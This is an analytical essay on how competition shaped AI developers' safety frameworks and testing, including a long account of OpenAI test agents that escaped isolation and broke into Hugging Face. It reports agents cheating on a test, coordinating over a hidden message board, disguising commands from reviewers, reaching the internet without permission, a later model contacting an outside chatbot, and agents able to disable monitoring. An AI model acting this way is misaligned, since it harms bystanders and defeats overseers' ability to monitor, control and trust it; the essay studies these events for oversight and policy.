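Unlike the developers in these models, real developers make promises about how careful they will be. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. The best-known part of Anthropic's framework was a promise to hold a model back if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew most of that promise and named competition as a main reason.

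### How the promise worked

Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds, each of which required a set of safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers. Other thresholds concerned research on AI itself. The highest of these was the ability to fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

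Anthropic ran its full tests whenever a model was at least four times ahead of the last fully tested one on a measure of effective computing power, or when six months' worth of smaller improvements had built up. Testers used versions without safety training, because that training could hide what a model was able to do. If the company couldn't show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

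If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic could first try stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or passing questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. If that wasn't possible, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security measures were in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need these stronger steps.

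The policy changed what the company built. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the weapons risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic and led its later revision, thinks the company would not otherwise have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

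In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the change that May. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, and they may be good ones, but rules that a company can rewrite just before they apply don't constrain it much.

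### The revision of February 2026

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own plans, publish risk assessments and argue for stricter rules for everyone |
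| AI that helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better |
| AI that can replace an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals | No such threshold |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | At minimum, security against theft by states | Similar security, but as a recommendation to the industry |
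| Safeguards not ready | Stopgaps, then withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | A promised delay only in situations that depend on competitors |

Anthropic still promises to delay models that could fit two years of progress into one, but only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay if a competitor that can't make such an argument is close behind.

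The race models suggest that a promise to hold back would be most useful when the leader's lead is shrinking. In the 2013 model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes less care as its lead shrinks. Anthropic's promise to delay as leader also depends on its lead, since it lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." The company keeps its existing protections whatever its position, though.

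Anthropic has since made the gap a little smaller. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. It also revised its threshold for AI research. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect runaway self-improvement, so the company won't count it as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up its research but overall progress stays constant or slows. This definition is defensible, but it means that AI could do a very large share of the research without triggering the promise.

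### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

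Anthropic (2026), announcing the new version, also describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but ambiguous results made this hard. The company also argues that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could alone achieve some of the protections the highest levels seemed to require, such as security against the most capable states.

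Karnofsky adds that the old promise was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, so everyone involved had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to make convenient ones.

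Competition looks like a necessary part of the explanation for the change, though not all of it, and in this case the people who made the decision said so themselves. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and says its main purpose was to correct design flaws, so no single release by a rival explains the timing. But the flaws would have mattered much less without rivals. A company with no competitors could wait for the laboratory trials to finish, and a finding that a model was dangerous would delay the company but not threaten its place in the market. The ambiguity of the tests is a separate problem that would remain even in a monopoly.

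The old promise was weaker on paper than its critics remembered, and weaker than Anthropic made it sound in the 2026 text. Anthropic describes the old policy there as a commitment to keep risks acceptable "without regard to" what other developers did, but a footnote to the 2025 version allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones.

That footnote is central to the dispute over whether Anthropic broke its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collects this and similar testimony, including old forum comments in which an Anthropic researcher scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Mowshowitz argues that people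 relied on the promise, and that breaking it made trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. He also thinks the policy changed in substance, because the footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if someone else was crossing a threshold without them, while the new version lets Anthropic cross the threshold first.

Few of the critics he quotes wanted Anthropic to keep the policy as it was. Habryka calls the old version unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz prefers an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, says he never believed the policy.

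### Other promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had adopted a rival clause ten months earlier. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its name for its safety framework, in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions differ from Anthropic's:

| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
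|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Advance so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions | Only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Cross a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, add no meaningful overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
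| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Nothing in particular | Go ahead, unless it has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful | Publish a risk assessment, which the board and an oversight trust must approve if a comparison with rivals played a major role |

OpenAI can use its exception only after a rival has released something, and it must tell the public first. But staying more protective than the rival, as the clause requires, takes little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. If several companies used such a clause, the least careful developer would determine how far all of them could relax their safeguards, much as the least strict player in Polborn's model determines the risk for everyone.

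The condition about overall risk has a similar weakness. Suppose a reckless company has already created a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and each of four others would add a tenth of a percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each of the four could honestly call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to about 1.4 percent.

Fortune (2025) sought comment on OpenAI's clause from people including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Other critics found the framework too loose in general. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis, concludes that it "isn’t much of a commitment". It also expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks, and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to the most dangerous level of capability. OpenAI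 later published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European rules, which describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, classed a model as a critical risk only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous ability that people could already get elsewhere might not count.

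By the spring of 2025, at least four leading developers had made their precautions depend in some way on their rivals. This fits the claim that competition weakens precaution, since companies with different leaders and finances reached much the same position. But the companies read and copy each other's frameworks, so their positions are not independent evidence. If a company has never used such a clause, the clause is also evidence only of what the company fears.

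### Testing times and safety reports

Evidence about what companies actually do is patchier. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, down from several months in the past. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that testing had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI released the new framework shortly after these reports.

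Safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one and argued that the model was not at the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report the following month.

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that companies will test less as the leader's advantage shrinks, and OpenAI's advantage was much smaller in 2025 than when it was testing GPT-4. But two cases are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI's own explanation was that it had automated many of its tests. Automation can shorten an evaluation without making it worse, though it does little to reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for. It is a weaker excuse for late reports, because the companies had presumably done most of the work already and waiting a few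 weeks to publish it would have done them little harm beyond the lost time in the market.

Much of what was voluntary in 2025 is now law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and New York and the European Union have adopted similar requirements. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund consider these reports valuable because no other frontier company explained its decision to proceed in such a structured way, but they point out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Having to publish makes it harder to skip a report, but a company can still rush the tests behind it.

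### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, some weeks after withdrawing its general promise to hold models back, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could start finding and repairing flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

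Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). The danger was therefore not just marketing, although the public evidence supported only part of it.

No threshold in the company's framework required the restriction. The 2025 version listed cyberattacks among capabilities to watch but required no safeguards, and Anthropic had said only that it would consider phased releases or tiers of access. The February revision dropped the subject, so Anthropic's most visible act of restraint that spring depended on its managers' judgment. Karnofsky would presumably count this in favour of flexible policies. A critic could reply that such policies also leave managers free to release a model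 they should hold back.

On June 9, about two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, a stopgap the company had listed in its 2025 policy. On a favourable reading, this is how a safety framework should work: the developer finds a dangerous ability, limits access while it builds protections, and releases the model once those protections are ready.

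The dates also fit a commercial explanation. If Epoch AI's estimate is right and the trend continued, competitors would have needed until about November to match the model's ability to exploit flaws. Anthropic could have kept the model from the public for several more months before a rival's release made the restriction pointless. But a general release was also worth most during those months, because nobody else could sell anything as good. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's position as impossible because it is both the industry's self-appointed leader on safety and a competitor.

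To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know when the safeguards were ready and whether anyone at Anthropic had asked for more time. The episode shows that commercial pressure did not prevent a two-month delay by a company with a lead, but it is much weaker evidence about a company without one. The delay also hurt Anthropic less than a full pause would have, because the company could keep working on the model, let important organisations use it and benefit from the publicity.

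### Can companies race to the top?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks publicity of this kind can improve the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company can use "market-like forces" to change its competitors. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

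Recruitment is Amodei's most detailed example. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The effect is strongest when the careful company is also the leader, but Amodei acknowledges that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the field.

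The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have since added filters against biological weapons like those Anthropic built for ASL-3. Laws in California, New York and Europe then made parts of the practice compulsory. It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused, because governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and in 2024 many companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish them.

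Customers have rewarded Anthropic at least once. In early 2026, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported. But the refusal also created an opening for a competitor. Within hours of the Pentagon's decision to cut its use of Claude, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, so the public reaction may have influenced the terms. Customers may also be less likely to reward precautions against remote disasters, which seldom make headlines as this refusal did.

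The practices that spread most widely cost companies little. Publishing a framework is inexpensive, and Anthropic says that it could add ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs". However, no competitor matched Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause, and Anthropic dropped it before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been expensive. Tegmark told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic stood out only because it had talked most about safety. He argued that the companies could have escaped the race by asking governments to turn their voluntary commitments into law, but that they spent years stalling regulation instead.

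Another weakness of recruitment as a source of pressure is that a company benefits when it makes a promise, while any downside comes years later. If Habryka is right about what Anthropic's staff believed, the promise to pause helped attract people who might otherwise have refused to work at a frontier developer, and they had already joined when the company withdrew the promise. Candidates could protect themselves by judging a company more by what it has done than by what it promises. Amodei's evidence doesn't show whether they do this, and he is not a neutral source on the effects of his own recruiting.

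The revised policy keeps part of the race to the top. Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match any competitor whose precautions are clearly better, if it can do so at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay a model for this. It also sets itself public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. So a goal can produce useful work without any threat of a pause. Critics doubt that it can also produce work that conflicts with a launch date, and this project does not test that because it finished early.

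### Does one company's restraint lower the total risk?

Anthropic's case for conditional promises depends on the claim that a company holding back alone might achieve nothing, or even make the world less safe. Whether this is true depends on the danger in question.

When competitors sell similar models, one company's decision to hold back a dangerous model often does little to prevent misuse. If four companies sell a model that can help someone attack a power grid, the attacker will use the one with the weakest safeguards, even if a fifth company holds its model back. Holding back also does little to prevent theft when several other companies have equally capable models, because a thief needs only one set of weights.

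Loss of control differs from misuse because an accident can start at any developer. If five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9 percent. If one developer reduces its own chance to 0.1 percent, the total falls to 4.0 percent, even if its rivals take no extra care. Anthropic's 2026 policy applies the same two promises of delay to all catastrophic risks from its most capable models, although the argument for them is much stronger for misuse than for accidents.

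The calculation assumes that the other four carry on as before. Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If they sped up and became less careful, they could undo the gain. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a believable slowdown leads others to slow down as well. There is little evidence for either view. A cautious company that falls behind may also lose its influence over laws and industry practice, as Anthropic argues, but the same argument would justify almost any risk that helped a company stay in front.

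As Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic's old policy was to start with strong safeguards and lower them if others did not follow. Now it starts with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Two strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game differ in the same way. Both copy the rival after the first move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When two players who start with Safe meet, they stay safe for the whole race. Two who start with Unsafe stay unsafe throughout, although each would have played Safe if the other had. The comparison exaggerates the change in Anthropic's policy, because the company keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. But if every developer waits for the others to adopt the stronger measures, none will adopt them.

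Williams and Freund initially disliked the revised policy but came to prefer it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they see two alternatives to changing the policy openly. The company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the escape clause when the time came to pause, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk. They think honesty is better than a promise that nobody will keep. Their argument is persuasive about Anthropic's candour, but it doesn't show that the world is as safe as it would be if the company had meant the original promise. Williams and Freund also worry that others will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

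Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Nine months later, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, and OpenAI had briefly paused some of its training that autumn. Neither prediction has clearly failed. Anthropic has stopped releasing new models to the general public, but that does not mean it has stopped developing them, and the length and cost of its pause are still unknown.

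A conditional promise is also hard to put into effect. Anthropic has to match its competitors only when it has strong evidence that all those with comparably powerful models have contained the risk, so one secretive or careless company is enough to keep the requirement from applying. Even a careful competitor may be unable to prove that it is careful without publishing test data it would rather keep private. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence, but only at companies that let them in.

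## OpenAI's testing and security before the Hugging Face attack

The promises in safety frameworks mostly concern models that a company is about to release, but in July 2026 the danger came from models that OpenAI was still testing. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from the computers where OpenAI had tried to isolate them. They broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives about how the company monitored its tests. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

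### Warnings from staff and outsiders

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI did not properly monitor its newest models during testing. According to the employees, the executives replied that the release dates came first, and the company added no security protocols.

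The evidence is messages that the reporters saw and accounts from employees whom OpenAI had not authorised to speak. The messages are stronger evidence because the employees wrote them before anyone knew about the attack. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' accounts. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

Independent security researchers told the newspaper that they had recently found bugs that let them read OpenAI staff's internal communications. Other flaws would have let them see the company's code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. These flaws had no known role in the July attack, but they suggest that security was also weak in parts of the company that had little to do with testing schedules.

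Similar complaints go back years. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. After OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, several former employees said they weren't surprised.

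Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had no mass-market product and faced much less commercial pressure than in 2026. If its security was already poor then, the explanation probably includes habit or inexperience, not competition alone. The conclusion about management's priorities is also an impression that some employees formed in conversation. The later exchange is better evidence because the employees raised a specific problem and the executives gave a specific reason.

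### The attack and the signs before it

The tests measured how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do at their most capable. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mostly in an attempt to cheat on the test.

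METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They seem to have acted mainly to find out how the test was scored. In about 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, which could have misled a person reading those records about what happened.

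The damage was small compared with a catastrophe. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But the incident was a loss of control, because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days before the company noticed. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

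OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this, but the tests and training went on |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to the hacking tests and advised that there was no need to stop them |
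| July 4 to 6 | Heavy agent activity crashed a shared service, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about |
| July 7 | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
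| July 19 to 21 | A new alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and told the public |

The decisions of June 27 and July 7 are harder to excuse than the original gap in monitoring, because by then staff had seen agents do, on a smaller scale, much of what they would do in the attack. OpenAI attributes the failure to poor communication, since the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The on-call staff in June knew about it but considered the tests safe enough to continue. OpenAI does not say that a release date influenced either decision.

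OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes down while working and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the attack. The two employees had asked for a precaution close to the monitoring that these tests lacked.

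Wanting to measure a model's full abilities explains only some of the missing safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking. But OpenAI could have used a monitor that only watches, which would not have affected the results, though it would have taken computing power and staff time.

METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they do not explain why managers left the agents unwatched. OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to the agents' behaviour in late June and early July, and METR did not examine the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges considering, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage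 other companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, METR wants the right to interview staff in future investigations. Interviews could help to establish why people made the decisions they did.

### What OpenAI gave up afterwards

Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research for any task that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. By July 25, it had ended all training and use of the model that led the attack and restricted access to its weights.

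On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards at that level, so the company slowed Astra's development and delayed its release until the safeguards were ready, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on August 28, more than five weeks after disclosing the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons.

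OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much of this was due to the attack. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but wrote two weeks later that it had paused training after the attack to make its systems more secure. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra less than three weeks after it disclosed the attack, so the attack and those concerns probably both contributed. The framework's requirement may also have contributed. Critics had called the framework weak, but OpenAI followed it here even though doing so put it at some disadvantage.

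The new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for this. The figure is one of the few public estimates of the resources a frontier developer spends on a precaution. The monitors cover only some of OpenAI's work, and computing power is not the only limit on progress, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI develops models 20 percent more slowly.

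These measures did not prevent another escape. On September 20 a research model in a supposedly offline training environment found a way to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, much faster than in July, when detection took eleven days from the agents' return to the internet. A member of staff acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

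OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also stopped letting those models use tools, abandoned the run in which the escape occurred and planned to start a new one. Customers could still use ChatGPT throughout. The two pauses together lasted about three and a half weeks, although they covered different work. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the revenue or research progress it lost. It said only that the August changes involved "great cost and delays".

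During the September pause, OpenAI published guidelines for the written safety arguments that it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a frontier training run. In October it described a new offline training environment. It had its strongest models try to break out of this environment so that staff could fix the weaknesses they found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, brings the procedures together. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

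Each change addresses something that went wrong, but someone still has to give the order to stop. On June 27, the staff who could have asked for that order thought it unnecessary. To correct this, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June the tests continued by default. The rule will be most useful if executives can't waive it when a launch is near, which is the situation the two employees described.

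### The lawsuit and the price of neglect

Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's tests, and according to Trout, such victims depend almost entirely on liability law. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced.

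On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He also says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

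Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation by both, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, but these would be hard to calculate because the company never sold the model that led the attack. A court order to change its testing could cost OpenAI more than the penalties, because it could delay future models and the company could not drop the new procedures when a competitor caught up.

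Raising the expected cost of an incident can make monitoring worth the money. Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer saves $50 million a year by leaving its tests unmonitored, which creates a 5 percent yearly chance of a serious incident. If an incident costs the developer $200 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year, less than the developer saves. If lawsuits, repairs and delays raise the cost to $2 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year and monitoring is cheaper.

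Liability for a small accident can therefore reduce the chance of a much larger one. No company could pay for a catastrophe that costs trillions, but many could pay for a break-in at another company. The same monitoring helps prevent both. The effect depends on whether developers expect to be sued. If prosecutors act only after an attack that makes headlines, a developer may hope that its own incidents will get little attention.

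The lawsuit may also make companies less open. Part of Bonta's case relies on what OpenAI published, including an October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Other developers may decide to write less down or keep outside investigators away. But Bonta also complains about undisclosed incidents, which makes secrecy a source of liability too. Whether companies become more or less open will depend on how easily prosecutors can discover what a company has left out.

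### How far competition explains the neglect

The executives' reply to the two employees is the most direct evidence for the claim that competition weakened precaution. They gave the release schedule as their reason, and the employees had warned about a weakness that later mattered. A release schedule doesn't by itself show competition, since a company without rivals also makes plans and has investors to satisfy, but such a company would lose much less by missing a release date. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, as Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June, about a month before the attack.

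However, OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so its tests had no launch date to meet. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's main models, also took part in the attack, and both models went through the same testing system. Pressure to release other models may therefore have left the whole system badly monitored, but it does not explain why staff let these tests continue in June or resumed them in July. Competition might have affected those decisions in other ways, for instance if researchers were rushing to learn from the internal model, but there is no evidence of this.

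OpenAI may have underestimated its models. Its technical report attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test questions that were impossible to solve and agents that kept trying to solve them. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, has studied such risks for years, but she called the incident "absolutely wild" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and listed things that had surprised her. But Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

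Both descriptions are partly right, depending on the date. Before May, it was reasonable to doubt that agents would organise themselves across hundreds of separate tests. By early July, they had already communicated, reached the internet and taken over an internal service. OpenAI had good reason to expect another escape, though it could not have known that Hugging Face would be the target.

The harm to OpenAI also suggests that its managers misjudged the risk. The company saved some computing power and time, then lost weeks of training and faced a lawsuit. A manager who cared only about OpenAI's success, and who knew what the AI models could do, would have used the monitors. In the race models, by contrast, developers take risks knowingly because the expected gain is worth it to them. Competition could still be partly responsible, because people in a hurry are less likely to investigate a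 warning that might delay them.

Inexperience and rapid growth could explain the weak security before ChatGPT, the slow response to outside researchers and the failure to pass on what one team had seen in May. Those explanations are not fully separate from competition, though, because a company trying to outgrow its rivals adds staff and systems faster than it can set up clear responsibilities.

Other developers had similar problems. Every major AI lab, including Google, had reported cyber incidents by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured internet access, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents in the more than 141,000 test runs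 it reviewed, which also began with a mistake in an outside company's test environment. Its models reached real servers, and two of the affected organisations learned of this only when Anthropic told them, as the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

These incidents make it less likely that OpenAI's leadership is the whole explanation. But they can't show whether the common cause was competition or a new kind of danger that nobody had prepared for, because all these companies faced both. The ideal comparison would be a developer with equally capable models and no rivals, but none exists. The differences between the companies are more informative. OpenAI's incident was much larger than the others and happened in its own systems, after warnings from its staff.

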